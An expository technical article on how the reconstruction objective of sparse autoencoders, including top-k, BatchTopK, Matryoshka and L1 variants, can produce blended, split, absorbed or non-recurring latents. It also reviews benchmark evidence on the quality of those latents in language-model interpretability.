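A top-k autoencoder is trained to reduce squared error, and that objective has no term for features. Researchers hope that the true features also give the lowest error for a given k, so that a lower error at the same k means better latents. This is often the case, but several ways of lowering the error make the latents harder to interpret.

### Local PCA reconstructs better but has no shared latents

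Local PCA sorts inputs into regions and fits a separate PCA in each one. Budd and colleagues proved that, when the score is squared error plus a penalty of λ for each active latent, no model that applies one affine function per region can score better than local PCA. A top-k autoencoder is such a model, so local PCA with the same regions and the same k always has an error at least as low.

The optimal model keeps every component whose variance within the region is larger than λ. With λ = 1, a region with variances of 5, 2 and 0.5 gets two latents, and a region with variances of 3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets one. A top-k model would use the same k for both.

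The drawback is that a latent has no fixed meaning. On the three-armed star, local PCA can treat each arm as a region and use one latent. A value of 1 then means "one unit further out than average" along u₁ on one arm and along u₂ on another. In a top-k autoencoder, each latent adds the same direction wherever it is active, so a person has to work out its meaning only once.

Sharing directions also keeps the top-k model small. It has far too many possible supports to fit a separate PCA to each. A practical local PCA has far fewer regions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it beats a top-k model.

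### Too small a k rewards blended latents

Even with shared directions, the lowest error may come from directions that don't match the features. Suppose features A and B have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A is present in 80% of the inputs that contain B. If k = 1, a latent for B alone reconstructs (0, 1) exactly but misses A when the input is (1, 1), so its average squared error on inputs with B is 0.8. A latent with the blended direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs (1, 1) exactly and turns (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5, so its average is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With k = 2, separate latents for A and B would have no error, so blending reduces the error here only because k is too small.

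Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed the same effect in trained models. They generated data from five orthogonal features, with two present on average, and made one feature more likely to occur alongside each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of 2 active latents learned all five features. They then started a second autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features all picked up a component of the common one. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative. In a language model, this could give a latent for French poetry a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together.

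A larger test had 50 features, about 11 of them present at a time. With 11 active latents, the autoencoder recovered the features. With 18, many latents were still correct, but with 5, every latent was a blend of features. The model with 5 active latents still had a lower squared error (2.73) than a model with the true features and the same number of active latents (4.88), so choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct model. With 1 or 2 active latents, the trained models explained more than twice as much variance as the true features did.

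The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of blending. Most features are absent from any given input, so most unblended decoder directions should be nearly orthogonal to that input. Blended directions overlap with more inputs. A score based on this overlap was lowest at the correct number of active latents in the 50-feature test. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the score rose steeply when the number of active latents fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best when the autoencoder had around 200 active latents.

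Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most published sparse autoencoders have too few active latents, many of them fewer than 100. Delisle and Tan's comparison with PCA used 64, so part of the top-k advantage there could come from blending. But 200 isn't a general rule. With 750 active latents in Gemma, some latents seemed less blended and others more, so the best number may differ from latent to latent. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, reports that Gao and colleagues found single latents in GPT-2 most useful for classification when 64 to 128 were active.

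PCA components also blend correlated features at any k, because the components' values must be uncorrelated. Blending alone therefore doesn't make top-k latents worse than dense ones.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Three other distortions arise because a code with fewer active latents leaves more of the budget for the rest of the input. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe them as follows:

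- **Splitting:** several narrow latents replace a general one. Instead of a latent for punctuation marks, the autoencoder has separate latents for commas, periods and question marks.
- **Absorption:** a general latent survives but has gaps. A latent for female names is active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own latent.
- **Composition:** one latent represents a combination of independent features, such as "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

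A short calculation shows how absorption can reduce the number of active latents. Let p be the direction for "female name" and c the direction for "Lily", both of length 1 and at right angles. A female name other than "Lily" gives the input p, and "Lily" gives p + c. An autoencoder with a latent for p and a latent for c reconstructs both inputs exactly, but it uses two active latents for "Lily".

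The second latent's decoder direction can instead be p + c, with encoder rows p − c and c. The raw values are then 1 and 0 for the input p, and 0 and 1 for p + c. Both reconstructions are still exact, but each input needs only one active latent. In a top-k model, the latent no longer needed for "Lily" can represent something else in the text, which lowers the total error. The first latent now means "female name other than Lily". If every name gets its own latent in this way, the general latent disappears and the feature has split.

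Combining features into a single latent also reduces the number of active latents. Six latents, one for each of three colors and three shapes, can describe every colored shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, and a wider autoencoder has room for all nine.

Dalili and Mahdavi proved a related result for autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Suppose a feature fills a plane, and the dictionary already contains two orthogonal directions that can reconstruct it. For the input (1, 1), both latents have a value of 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. An additional latent along the diagonal reconstructs the same input with a value of 1.41, so adding it improves the objective. The proof doesn't cover top-k, which has no such penalty. For top-k, the argument for splitting multidimensional features is their covering theorem, which applies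 when a feature has more dimensions than there are active latents to cover it.

Real dictionaries contain all three distortions. In a small language model trained on children's stories, a sparse autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the matching latent was not active on "Lily" or "Sue". A researcher who relied on this latent could wrongly conclude that the language model doesn't treat "Lily" as a female name.

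*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) studies composition by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The paper also reports adding latents from wider autoencoders to narrower ones. Some reduced the narrower model's error, so they carried information it had missed. Others increased the error unless they replaced similar latents already there, so they mostly described the same information in a sparser way. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that only about a third of the latents in an autoencoder twice as wide represent new concepts.

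The top-k model's advantage over PCA also comes partly from its width. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 runs, going from 2d to 8d latents reduced the error by a quarter. If two thirds of the added latents mainly split or combine concepts the model already had, much of that gain may not come from new features.

### Giving up reconstruction for cleaner latents

If these distortions lower the error, preventing them should raise it. This can be tested with a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which is trained so that its general latents are useful on their own. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. It must reconstruct the input five times, using only the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and then all of them. The training objective is the sum of the five squared errors, plus the usual term for dead latents. If the latent for "Lily"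 is not among the first 2,048, the general latent for female names has to stay active on "Lily", because otherwise the smallest group can't reconstruct the information that the name is female.

Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption using the first letters of words. They trained classifiers to find the direction that represents, say, "starts with S", and identified the latents that match it. They then counted how often those latents failed to activate on words starting with S while a latent for the specific word activated instead. The table compares two autoencoders, each with an average of 40 active latents.

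| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka model explained two percentage points less variance but almost eliminated absorption on this test. A language model could describe its latents about as easily as those of BatchTopK. With larger numbers of active latents, substituting its reconstructions into Gemma did no more damage than substituting BatchTopK's, even though the Matryoshka reconstructions had higher squared error. The Matryoshka model took about 50% longer to train.

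Dalili and Mahdavi instead use subspace groups, in which six latents become active together so that one group can hold a whole multi-dimensional feature. They compared these groups with top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on GPT-2, at the same width and about the same number of active latents. The middle column gives the best result of those three autoencoders.

| Measure | Best of the three | Groups of six |
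|---|---|---|
| Language-model loss recovered | 99.7% (BatchTopK) | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption | 21.4% (BatchTopK) | 8.7% |
| Absorption in concept families | 46.4% (Matryoshka) | 23.9% |
| Predicting the family member | 68.9% (BatchTopK) | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 88.4% (Matryoshka) | 83.2% |

The concept families are sets such as weekdays, months, countries and colors. To test prediction for weekdays, for example, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the group that best detected them and trained a classifier to tell from the group's six values which weekday the text mentioned. The other autoencoders could use up to six separate latents, so the number of decoder directions was the same.

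The comparison on concept families is less fair because it scores a group against single latents. With groups of two instead of six, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka result. Average first-letter absorption, which scores latents individually in every model, rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

The last row shows the opposite. A group that covers days, months, years and seasons is harder to describe in one phrase than a latent for "Tuesday". Grouping therefore captures concepts more completely but makes each unit less specific. Which of these counts as cleaner depends on what the researcher wants to know.

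The two studies' results also conflict on Matryoshka. In Gemma, its first-letter absorption was a tenth of BatchTopK's, but in GPT-2 BatchTopK did better. The studies differ in language model, width, number of active latents and details of the measure, so it isn't clear which of these explains the conflict.

### Equally good reconstructions with different latents

If reconstruction error determined the latents, two training runs that reached the same error would find the same latents. Delisle and Tan tested this on ten language models. They measured a latent's importance by how much the language model's loss rose when they set the latent to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a latent as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a decoder direction from another run.

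In the five most affected models, around nine in ten of the 50 most important latents did not recur, compared with roughly half of 50 random ones. The most important latents are the ones a researcher would examine first.

The dominant direction is again the cause. Most top-k models rebuild it from several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. Setting one of these latents to zero breaks the cancellation, which damages the reconstruction and makes the latent look important. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they tested. Only about 1% of latents help rebuild the direction, but their share of total importance was up to 66 times their share of the latents.

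The top-k objective doesn't favor one such combination over another, but adding a small penalty on the latents' values favors combinations with a smaller total. One latent along the dominant direction can reconstruct the input (6, 0) with a value of 6, while two latents at an angle need values of 5 each, or 10 in total. The results below show the effect of adding this penalty to the top-k objective for GPT-2.

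| GPT-2 | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 latents that recur | 6.4% | 94.9% |
| Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction | 0.1394 | 0.1387 |
| Average number of active latents | 64.00 | 63.47 |

The versions with and without the penalty reconstruct almost equally well, but the important latents reappear in the next run with the penalty and mostly don't without it. The penalty doesn't make these latents simpler, though, or give the dominant direction a single latent of its own. The number of latents partly aligned with that direction rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50.

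Delisle and Tan also tried starting training with one latent along the dominant direction. The typical number of partly aligned latents fell from 65 to one, and recurrence among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%. But this simpler set of latents reconstructed the vectors less well outside the dominant direction, where unexplained variance rose from 0.149 to 0.165.

Autoencoders with an L1 penalty generally reconstruct less well than top-k autoencoders, but their important latents were the most reproducible. In each of the eight models tested, 95% to 100% of their top 50 recurred. For top-k, the figure was 5.5% to 10% in five models, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B, and 80.5% and 90% in the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction is weaker. Changing how latents are ranked can help without any retraining. Delisle and Tan excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, then tried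 to make the language model switch between "is" and "are" by changing five highly ranked latents. The success rate rose from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B, 9.0% in GPT-2 and 4.2% in Qwen.

Recurrence alone doesn't prove that a latent matches a feature. PCA gives the same components every time on the same data, apart from their signs, as long as their variances differ. It can still merge two features into one component.

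### What the benchmarks find

The largest comparison of reconstruction with other qualities is *SAEBench*, which covers more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven kinds. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK best preserved the language model's performance, top-k came second and Matryoshka fifth. Yet with 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka scored best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and how accurately a single latent classifies concepts. *SAEBench* concludes that a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity doesn't reliably improve performance on other tasks.

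Widening the autoencoders from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to describe, but it worsened absorption in every kind of autoencoder, though only slightly in Matryoshka ones. Increasing the number of active latents improved reconstruction and reduced absorption, but often made latents harder for people to interpret.

Part of this disagreement may come from the measures. David Chanin, one of the researchers behind SAEBench, later audited six of its tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using two of them:

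- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. On artificial data, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, whose latents were the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the latents for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether only that class becomes harder to recognize. When the test removed 50 latents or more, scores got worse as training continued, in every autoencoder that Chanin tested.

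SCR's results also depended on how many latents the test removed. The correlation between SCR scores and how well the decoder directions matched the true ones was +0.65 when the test removed 10 latents and −0.64 when it removed 500. With 500 removed, better autoencoders therefore tended to score lower.

Both tests are among the five measures on which Matryoshka won. Classification from a few latents was more reliable. On artificial tasks that mixed features inside and outside the autoencoder's range, its score correlated at 0.55 to 0.82 with how well the latents matched the true directions. Chanin could not check the fifth measure, RAVEL, against true features because it requires a real language model. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about, for example, a city without altering others. Its main score varied little between repeated runs. The audit didn't cover absorption.

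Noise in the scores could by itself make reconstruction and feature quality look unrelated. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka models, only 7 of 34 scores distinguished them reliably, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. The rankings of these models by different measures had an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four very different models.

Tests with known features avoid part of this problem, and they also show that autoencoders can reconstruct well without learning the features. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, BatchTopK explained most of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. *SynthSAEBench* reports that autoencoders with a greedy encoder, which chooses latents one at a time, reconstructed better by using the overlap between features, without learning the true features. A better encoder could therefore increase the top-k model's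 reconstruction advantage over PCA, as O'Neill and Klindt's result suggests, without improving its latents. Conversely, single latents in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder controls predicted concepts nearly as well as trained ones, despite a much higher reconstruction error.

### When both improve together

Replacing L1 with top-k is the main example of a large gain in reconstruction with no apparent loss in the quality of the latents. Their quality needed checking because Anthropic's interpretability team had earlier replaced the L1 penalty with a tanh-based one, which improved reconstruction at equal sparsity but made the latents harder to interpret.

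In June 2024, two members of the team, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly, compared L1 autoencoders with top-k autoencoders and a variant called gated autoencoders. The top-k and gated autoencoders had much lower reconstruction error than the L1 autoencoders for the same number of active latents. They then scored 100 latents by hand, without knowing which model each came from, on two five-point scales: how consistently the latent followed a pattern and how complex the pattern was. They found no discernible difference between the models. An automated test on 200 to 250 latents from each of four models gave a similar result. A top-k model with k = 20 scored as well as an L1 model with far higher error.

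The blinded test covered only the stronger activations, because the weaker ones looked different enough to reveal the type of model. It also divided 100 latents among several models, so it could have missed a small difference. In a top-k model with k = 100, Anthropic found dozens of latents that were active on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. The team took this as a reason to use fewer active latents, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later concluded that most sparse autoencoders already have too few.

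SAEBench's results also support top-k over L1. The L1 autoencoders had the worst reconstruction, and all the other kinds beat them on absorption and RAVEL. L1 did best only at classifying concepts from a single latent when more than 200 latents were active. Longer training also tends to improve both reconstruction and features. On most of SAEBench's measures, top-k and L1 models improved most in the first 50 million tokens and kept improving slowly up to 500 million.

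A large difference in error, such as the one between L1 and top-k, thus seems to predict the quality of the latents better than the two-point difference between BatchTopK and Matryoshka does. PCA's error is often several times that of a top-k model, but these benchmarks rank sparse autoencoders against one another and include no PCA with the same number of active components.
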